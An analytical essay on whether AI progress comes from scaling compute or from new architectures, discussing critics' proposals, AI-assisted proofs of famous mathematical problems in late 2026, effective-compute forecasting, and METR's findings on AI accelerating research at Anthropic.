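In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern drew a bolder conclusion from GPT-3, which in 2020 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network and still benefited from the added size. Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers find an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

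Anthropic's Dario Amodei is close to this view. In February 2026 he said he still believed his 2017 "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basics such as compute, data and a training objective that scales. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that his company split its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas, and that he expected to need both. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was ending and an age of research was beginning. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

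The critics disagree about what has to change. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, co-founded one earlier that year, and Sutton now has one too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs. The table compares their proposals with architecture in the strict sense, the fixed plan of a network's computation.

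| Who | What should change | Is it a change of architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Mozer and colleagues | The network should be able to take more dependent steps | Yes |
| LeCun | The system should predict abstract states of the world instead of tokens, and plan with those predictions | Partly: it also changes the training objective |
| Sutton | The system should keep learning from its own experience while in use | Mostly not: it changes when and from what the system learns |
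| Chollet | A neural network should guide a search for programs that solve each new problem | Partly: much of the work happens outside the network |
| Marcus | Neural networks should work together with symbolic tools | Mostly not: the tools can be separate software |

An experiment that swaps one kind of layer for another therefore tests only the proposal in the first row. Even if no such swap helped, Sutton could still be right about learning and Marcus about tools.

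### The case for scale

Supporters of scale rarely set out their argument in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Lower prediction error brings stable abstractions, a steady character and coherent long-range conduct.
3. Changes of architecture only shift the curve, so that a model reaches the same error with less compute.
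4. Therefore enough compute will bring all three properties, even without a new architecture.

**Does error keep falling?** The scaling laws support the first premise within the range researchers have tested, but reducing error this way requires more text as well as more compute. Developers can generate text or build simulated worlds for models to practice in, though Sutton calls this a "big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the world.

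His co-founder Khurram Javed adds that people have to decide which artificial data is good. In his example, a specialist would have to work out what data teaches a drone to navigate by echolocation before anyone could generate it. The Sequoia Capital interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers keep correcting the simulator wherever it differs from the road, so human expertise is still the limit.

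That answer is good for cars and drones but much weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker can reject a bad step without an expert's help, and a model can generate as many attempts as the laboratory will pay for. So running out of human text should hold models back least on problems whose answers a program can check.

METR's figures also suggest that progress in prediction has not stalled, since they show OpenAI's loss falling about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before. But a fixed scaling law and steadily growing compute would not produce a sudden acceleration, so the method, the data or the rate at which OpenAI added compute must have changed.

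**Does lower error bring the three properties?** The best reason to think so is that predicting text well eventually requires understanding its subject. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a 2019 blog post in which Scott Alexander imagined asking GPT-2 for the sum of 4,008 and 2,006. He expected it to fail because it could barely count past five. He thought a very similar program with a thousand times the data and computation would succeed, because it would notice the pattern in sentences that contain "plus". He then argued that a program with almost unlimited resources that could predict the next line of any proof must have learned how mathematics works.

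Sutton rejects the general form of this argument. He told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the training problems but does nothing to favor one that generalizes well. A network could fit a thousand word problems about trains by learning to add the speeds or by memorizing the answers.

A supporter of scale can answer that memorizing many answers takes more storage than learning a rule. If each answer takes 10 bits, a million answers take 10 million bits, while the rule for adding speeds might take a few hundred. As the training data grows, a network with limited capacity can memorize a smaller share of the answers, so training increasingly favors the rule. This explains why larger training sets can produce better abstractions. It doesn't guarantee that the network will apply the rule however a problem is worded, and the leading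 models of late 2026 still fail particular rewordings of problems they otherwise solve.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. An experiment could refute the weak hypothesis, but they argue that nothing could refute the strong one, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability is missing, a supporter can always say that the model is still too small.

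Some of the apparent suddenness comes from scoring, as Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A researcher who tracked single digits would see steady improvement and could forecast the jump. The strong hypothesis is therefore testable, but only if researchers name the ability and choose the measure in advance.

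The second premise has a more basic problem when applied to character, because perfect prediction would make a model better at continuing any character, including one that is going wrong. If an adviser in a conversation has started to flatter the user, the most likely continuation is more flattery, and a perfect predictor will produce it. Self-conditioning, in which a model copies its own earlier mistakes, is another example.

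Reinforcement learning can correct this, because it rewards the right answer instead of the likely one. Amodei counts it as part of scaling, since performance on the tasks it trains on also rises steadily with compute. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument from one about error in predicting text, as in the first premise, to one about success on tasks that somebody chose and scored. To train a steady character this way, a laboratory first has to decide what counts as one and then find a way to score it.

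**Does architecture only shift the curve?** The measurements are mixed. Replacing LSTMs with transformers seems to have made error fall faster with compute, while adding recurrent layers to a modern transformer saved a roughly constant share of the compute. Critics can fairly object that most designs trained at great expense are similar to each other. Liu and Gore's theory implies that quite different designs would share an exponent too, but so far only tests on transformers have confirmed this.

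Gwern's version also begins with "once we find a scalable architecture", so someone who holds it can accept that architecture mattered enormously in the past. The disagreement is about whether the search for such an architecture is over, which a curve fitted to transformers cannot show.

Even if all three premises were true, it would follow only that some amount of compute is enough. That amount might be a hundred or a billion times today's budgets.

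### The case for new architecture

The opposing argument has a similar shape:

1. Present designs lack a capacity that at least one of the three properties requires.
2. Training the same design with more compute cannot supply that capacity.
3. Scaffolds and written reasoning cannot stand in for it.
4. Therefore at least one of the properties requires a new architecture.

The strength of the argument depends on which capacity the critic means. If it is taking more dependent steps in a single pass than the layers allow, the first two premises have good mathematical support, but the third fails because the model can write out its reasoning. If it is changing the weights during use, the first two premises are true almost by definition, and the dispute is over whether notes are a good enough substitute.

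Sutton's list is longer, giving his ideal agent four learned parts: a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a way of representing the current situation, and a model of what will happen if the agent acts. He told Patel that a language model lacks the last of these because it has learned what a person would say next rather than what will happen in the world.

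Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model is never surprised and nothing in it changes if the user responds differently. Patel pointed out that a model working on a math problem often notices that its approach is failing and starts again.

Both are partly right. When the client's billing system rejects a date, the laboratory's agent can read the error message and try something else in the same session, as Patel described. In a new session without notes, it may repeat the mistake. The agent clearly lacks a way to retain what it learns from unexpected results across sessions, which is a narrower capacity than a model of the world.

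Sutton also said that language models have no goal, since predicting tokens doesn't change the world. That is a fair description of pretraining, but when Patel mentioned the International Math Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. If further training can give the same kind of network a goal, then lacking one is not a permanent feature of the architecture.

The second premise is hard to test when the missing capacity is "good generalization". Patel argued that models had progressed from simple addition to Olympiad problems, which looks like generalizing more and more widely. Sutton objected that nobody knows what the models have already seen, that researchers adjust their methods by hand until something generalizes, and that a problem with only one solution may not test generalization at all. Each objection is reasonable, but if all three are accepted,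 almost no success would count as evidence against his view. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same fault in the strong scaling hypothesis.

A supporter of scale might suggest starting with a language model and adding the missing kind of learning. Patel pressed Sutton on this more than once. Sutton conceded that nothing rules it out in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about why. His objection is about how researchers behave, so one company with enough patience could prove it wrong.

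The third premise has weakened the most since these critics first made it. LeCun argued for years that a model that writes one token after another must eventually go wrong, because each token carries some risk of error and the risks compound. This is the same calculation as in the horizon formula, and it has the same weakness. It ignores error correction, and reasoning models and scaffolds now repair many mistakes.

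On memory, critics can still cite Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so nobody can teach an agent in advance about the particular clients and colleagues it will meet. This is a good argument for learning on the job, but it leaves open whether that learning has to happen in the weights. So far, agents have managed about a week of work using notes.

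The argument for new architecture also depends on what "architecture" means. Marcus counts symbolic tools as part of the new design he thinks AI needs. By that definition, a language model with a proof checker already has the new architecture. The conclusion that AI needs a new architecture may then be true, but it no longer conflicts with what most developers are doing.

### The mathematics of late 2026

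In November and December 2026, AI systems helped settle three famous problems that many people had expected to stay open for years. The results are a good test of both arguments because the systems could not have copied the answers from their training text.

One is the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, for closed subspaces other than zero and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how an internal Claude research model proved in a five-page paper that it does not.

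Claude built on a construction that OpenAI had published in October for an easier version of the problem. It read the construction on November 5 and had its proof nine days later. OpenAI's operator consists of separate blocks, whereas Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version from scratch. Three different proof checkers accepted it, and the formal statement matched the original question.

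The second result concerns class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization fails in number systems that extend the whole numbers. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted many statistics of these groups. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Google DeepMind's Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved one of these predictions. It states that, for a large family of number systems, the part of the class group connected with the number 5 has an average size of exactly 2. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work.

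The third is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers the next day. According to Alpöge's account, summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

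These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only recombine what people have already written, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to cover most human mathematics too. They also refute the strong form of LeCun's argument about compounding errors. To have an even chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake, a system would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million. Claude did not need that accuracy, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the system can try again. The results do not refute the weaker claim that long chains of work tend to fail where nothing catches the errors.

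Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. After the hypothesis was proved, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that AI could not have done it alone, because it needed an exceptional mathematician, the symbolic system Lean, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had written over many years. He compared the proof to the 1997 chess victory, which led to little outside chess.

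His point about human guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis but does not hold for AI mathematics in general. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, describes six papers that Google posted on November 25. According to Google's notes, Cogentic started from the bare statements of the problems and worked without a human mathematician. One paper improved a limit, unchanged since 1992, on the time needed to factor large numbers.

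His point about checking is stronger. Mathematics is unusual in that a program can confirm a correct answer with near certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the same methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that tests made this possible, but disagree about how much important work has answers that can be tested. Sutton's position holds up better than Marcus's, since Sutton had told Patel in 2025 that proving theorems is closer to ordinary planning than to learning about the physical world.

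The three results are almost useless as evidence about scale and architecture, because the companies have not published the designs of these models or the compute behind them. A supporter of scale can say that Claude and Gemini were developed from models that learned to predict text, and that more training and longer reasoning account for the remaining improvement. A supporter of new architecture can say that the breakthroughs came only after developers added reinforcement learning, teams of agents and proof checkers. Outsiders also do not know whether the internal models contain new kinds of layer.

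Even the proof checker is consistent with both arguments. Marcus sees Lean as the symbolic component that neural networks always lacked, while someone who follows *The Bitter Lesson* can see it as similar to the rules of chess, a source of reliable feedback that lets search and learning use as much computation as is available. Mathlib is harder to reconcile with the second view because it is a huge store of knowledge that people wrote down by hand.

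The companies could settle part of this without revealing much. They could give an older and a newer model the same open problems, with and without the checker and the other agents, and hold the inference compute fixed. Comparing the networks' designs would take more work, including new training runs with equal compute.

### Does architecture decide what compute is worth?

Many people settle on a compromise in which compute drives progress and architecture determines how much progress each unit of compute produces. Hassabis's equal division of effort and Sutton's preference for algorithms that scale both fit this view, but it may only be a new way of describing whatever happens.

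If F(old, C) is the score that the old design reaches with training compute C, the new design's compute-equivalent gain is the factor g for which

F(new, C) = F(old, g × C)

The value of g is above 1 if the new design does better and below 1 if it does worse, and we say that the new architecture makes compute more or less effective accordingly. Some value of g will always fit the result, as long as the old design could reach the same score with some amount of compute. No experiment could contradict the compromise, because g only restates the result.

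It becomes a real claim if g must be the same for every task, but then it is false. The Olmo hybrid saved more compute on exam questions than on web text, and it beat the transformer on the longest documents but not on the shortest. No single number for the value of its architecture fits all of these results.

Letting g vary with the task and budget fits the facts better, but then someone has to predict its values before the experiment. The theory about which tasks an architecture can express compactly is an attempt to do this, although the result of its own test of negative eigenvalues was evidence against it.

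The equation also has no solution in some cases, and these are the cases critics care about. If the old design levels off at 80% and the new one reaches 90%, no value of g satisfies it. The same is true when a model with frozen weights and no notes has to remember Monday's instruction on Tuesday, though a simple text file solves that problem. The file does little for a model that drifts into flattery, so a fix for one property may not help with another.

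Supporters of scale are therefore betting that g exists for every property that matters, and that it is small enough for extra compute to make up the difference. Their opponents are betting that for at least one of these properties, g either does not exist or is so large that nobody could afford the compute. Both bets can be made precise. For instance, someone could predict that at every budget up to a thousand times Chinchilla's, a hybrid will need at most half as much training compute as a transformer to report a folder's contents correctly after a thousand commands, with neither model writing out its steps. Unlike the compromise in its usual form, that prediction could easily turn out to be wrong.

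## What the answer means for forecasts

Forecasters cannot wait for someone to win those bets. Many of them combine compute and methods into a single number, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better methods

Effective compute is physical compute, the training compute a laboratory actually uses, multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of its methods over some earlier method. If a laboratory uses 100 times as much physical compute as before, and its new methods make each operation worth ten old ones, its effective compute has grown a thousandfold. A forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs and then projects when a laboratory will have it.

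The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, uses a model of this kind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the project originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated programmer. They add that people strongly disagree about how horizons will grow with effective compute, and that the growth assumption chosen can change the predicted date enormously.

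Misjudging how fast methods improve has badly damaged past forecasts. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that methods would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% to a 243-fold gain. Whether forecasters can project the 200% rate into the future depends on how much of that improvement would have happened without the growth in compute.

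### Two forecasts that agree until compute stops

Suppose physical compute grows fourfold each year and better methods double what each unit of it can do, so effective compute grows eightfold. One forecaster thinks methods improve independently of compute, because researchers keep having ideas. Another thinks the gain from methods always equals the square root of the growth in physical compute. Now suppose physical compute stops growing after three years.

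| | Start | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Effective compute, independent methods | 1 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Effective compute, methods that depend on compute | 1 | 512 | 512 |

The two forecasts are identical for three years, so steady growth during that time cannot show which forecaster is right. They then differ by a factor of eight. If physical compute kept doubling every year instead of stopping, the forecasts would end at about 32,800 and 11,600.

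The second forecaster's assumption is extreme, because people can still find better methods for a fixed budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a case in between, based on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains grow with scale. As compute grew from 2017 to 2025, better methods improved efficiency 21,400-fold, doubling it about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, they improved it only 155-fold, doubling it every 13 months. Over a three-year freeze, the faster rate would give a 42-fold gain and the slower one less than sevenfold. Even the slower rate may be too high, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which a laboratory can do only once.

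This evidence seems to imply that AI could not improve itself very far without new hardware, but Forethought points out that it could also support the opposite conclusion. If each increase in compute makes new methods worth using, we can infer little from the past about how many remain to be found at larger budgets. AI researchers working with training runs of 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that are useless at 10²⁷.

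The evidence also comes from pretraining, while much recent progress came from reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. If most future gains depend on scale, a legal cap on training runs would slow progress more than earlier estimates implied. Trying to hold back new methods while compute keeps growing would work less well, because larger experiments make the better methods more obvious.

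### How long physical compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year so far. A forum comment on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives a lower figure, 12-fold every two years since 2022, or about 3.5-fold a year. The comment counts the gigawatt-scale systems of 2026 as the second of three rapid steps, which would put the third around 2028.

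Power is one reason to expect a slowdown. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that under governments' stated policies, data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth.

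Three quarters of the increase is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run 43 gigawatts of equipment continuously. A one-gigawatt training system whose computation grew fivefold a year would need 125 gigawatts after three years if its chips got no more efficient. If they did 40% more computation per watt each year, that one system would still take up the whole increase in about three years. Longer training runs would help a little, but fivefold growth is very unlikely to last until 2030 in this scenario.

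The supply of chips supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of leading models grows about 5-fold. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of the world's supply will roughly double every year. If the largest run used 3% of the supply today, the largest run in five years would need nearly all of the supply at that time.

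Money looks less restrictive for now. The average dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold a year. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But companies have spent investors' money ahead of revenue, so a loss of investor confidence could slow them sooner than these figures suggest.

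### Can faster researchers make up for scarce compute?

A slowdown in hardware would matter less if AI made the search for better methods much faster. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, doubts that it can do so for long. An AI can write the code for an experiment in hours instead of days, but the experiment still needs power, clean data and time on a cluster, so faster researchers may only lengthen the queue for the same machines.

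Defenders of *AI 2027* responded to this in 2025 by arguing that smarter researchers also use compute more efficiently. In a passage from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, preserved in a fan wiki's entry on *AI 2027*, they attribute about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better methods, so tenfold faster progress on methods would make overall progress five times faster even with constant compute. But this assumes that methods would have improved just as much without the growth in compute, and the work on scale-dependent gains calls that assumption into question.

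The two sides also disagree about how well labor can replace experiments. Let L be research labor, counting both people and AI, and let X be the compute available for experiments, with both starting at 1. Two simple formulas for the speed of progress on methods are

speed = √(L × X)

speed = 2 / (1/L + 1/X)

With ten times the labor and no extra compute, the first formula gives a speed of 3.2 and the second gives 1.8. With a thousand times the labor, the first gives 32 and the second just under 2. Better ideas can always make up for fewer experiments under the first formula, but under the second, only more compute can raise the limit on speed.

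### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic offers some evidence from inside a leading company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main published measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

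METR estimates that the pace has increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

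This acceleration is a measured change in a trend, so a forecaster can accept it without taking a view on compute and methods, but explaining it is harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most to this debate.

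Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to go twice as fast. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, all of the extra progress has to come from better methods, which she estimates must improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before. By the first formula above, that takes 4 to 9 times the labor if researchers get no extra compute for experiments. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

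Her result depends heavily on how much methods contributed in the past. Suppose physical compute doubles twice a year and better methods double its value once, for a total of three doublings. Doubling the pace of overall progress then requires six doublings a year. Compute still supplies two, so methods must supply four. They must therefore improve four times as fast as before, which takes 16 times the labor. If methods had added only 30% a year while compute grew fivefold, they would have to improve about eight times as fast, which would take more than 60 times the labor. Staff members report a far smaller figure, so either methods contributed more than 30% a year or the formula is wrong.

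Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic probably also gave its faster researchers more compute for experiments. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress on methods is proportional to

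L^0.55 × X^0.45

If L and X grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentive to buy it, and Anthropic's internal records could show that it bought much less.

### Why forecasts moved to 2027

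Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count this milestone as reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

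They read METR's figures as meaning that AI currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace |
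| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and growth stays exponential |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 | The trend continues |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 | The effect keeps growing steadily |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Software progress can feed on itself |
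| Full model, matched to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Automation keeps speeding up research |

Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The simple extrapolations assume that whatever caused the recent pace will continue, but not that methods matter more than compute. If Tadepalli is right, the causes of that pace include rapid growth in compute for experiments. Davidson's model and the full model depend more directly on whether AI labor can accelerate software. Adding a second condition to the full model, that the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May, makes its predicted date later.

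The project's earlier figures also show how quickly such forecasts can change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They expected growth in training compute and human labor to slow, not counting any help from AI. By November, the team judged AI's effect on research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

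### Dating a trend and dating a discovery

One possible milestone is a month-long project in which the agent still follows decisions from the first week. METR's latest results show a time horizon of about 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about 160 hours, or two doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in a little over seven months if the trend continues. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take about 14 months.

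If long-range coherence comes with scale, horizons should keep growing with effective compute and not stall at any particular length. Larger models should stay coherent over longer tasks than smaller ones from the same family, even with the same scaffold and amount of reasoning. If growth in physical compute slows, growth in horizons should slow too, unless better methods make up the difference.

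If long-range coherence depends on a discovery, such as a reliable way to learn during use, models should keep improving on short tasks while the length of the projects they can complete levels off. This might happen when a project produces more information than an agent can keep in its context window and notes. Extra compute would then help very little. After the discovery, even small models that used it should handle much longer projects, and other companies would probably copy it.

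A sudden improvement is ambiguous evidence, because a company may just have trained an unusually large model. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers this explanation for the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, and notes that if it is correct, later models might return to a slower pace of improvement. A steady trend is also ambiguous, since it may consist of many discoveries that happened to come at regular intervals.

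Extending a curve cannot give the date of a discovery. If the chance of making it is 10% a year, the median wait is 6.6 years, and there is a 10% chance that it takes more than 22. How much AI researchers could shorten the wait depends on the role of compute. If the annual chance of discovery rises in proportion to the speed of research, ten times the labor would cut the median to about two years under the first formula above and 3.6 years under the second.

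A forecaster can give weight to both accounts. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that the trend reaches month-long projects within 14 months, and a 30% chance that such projects need a discovery that has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The overall chance of success within 14 months is then about 73%, so doubts about scale barely affect the most likely date. But there is about a one-in-ten chance that no agent can complete such projects ten years from now.
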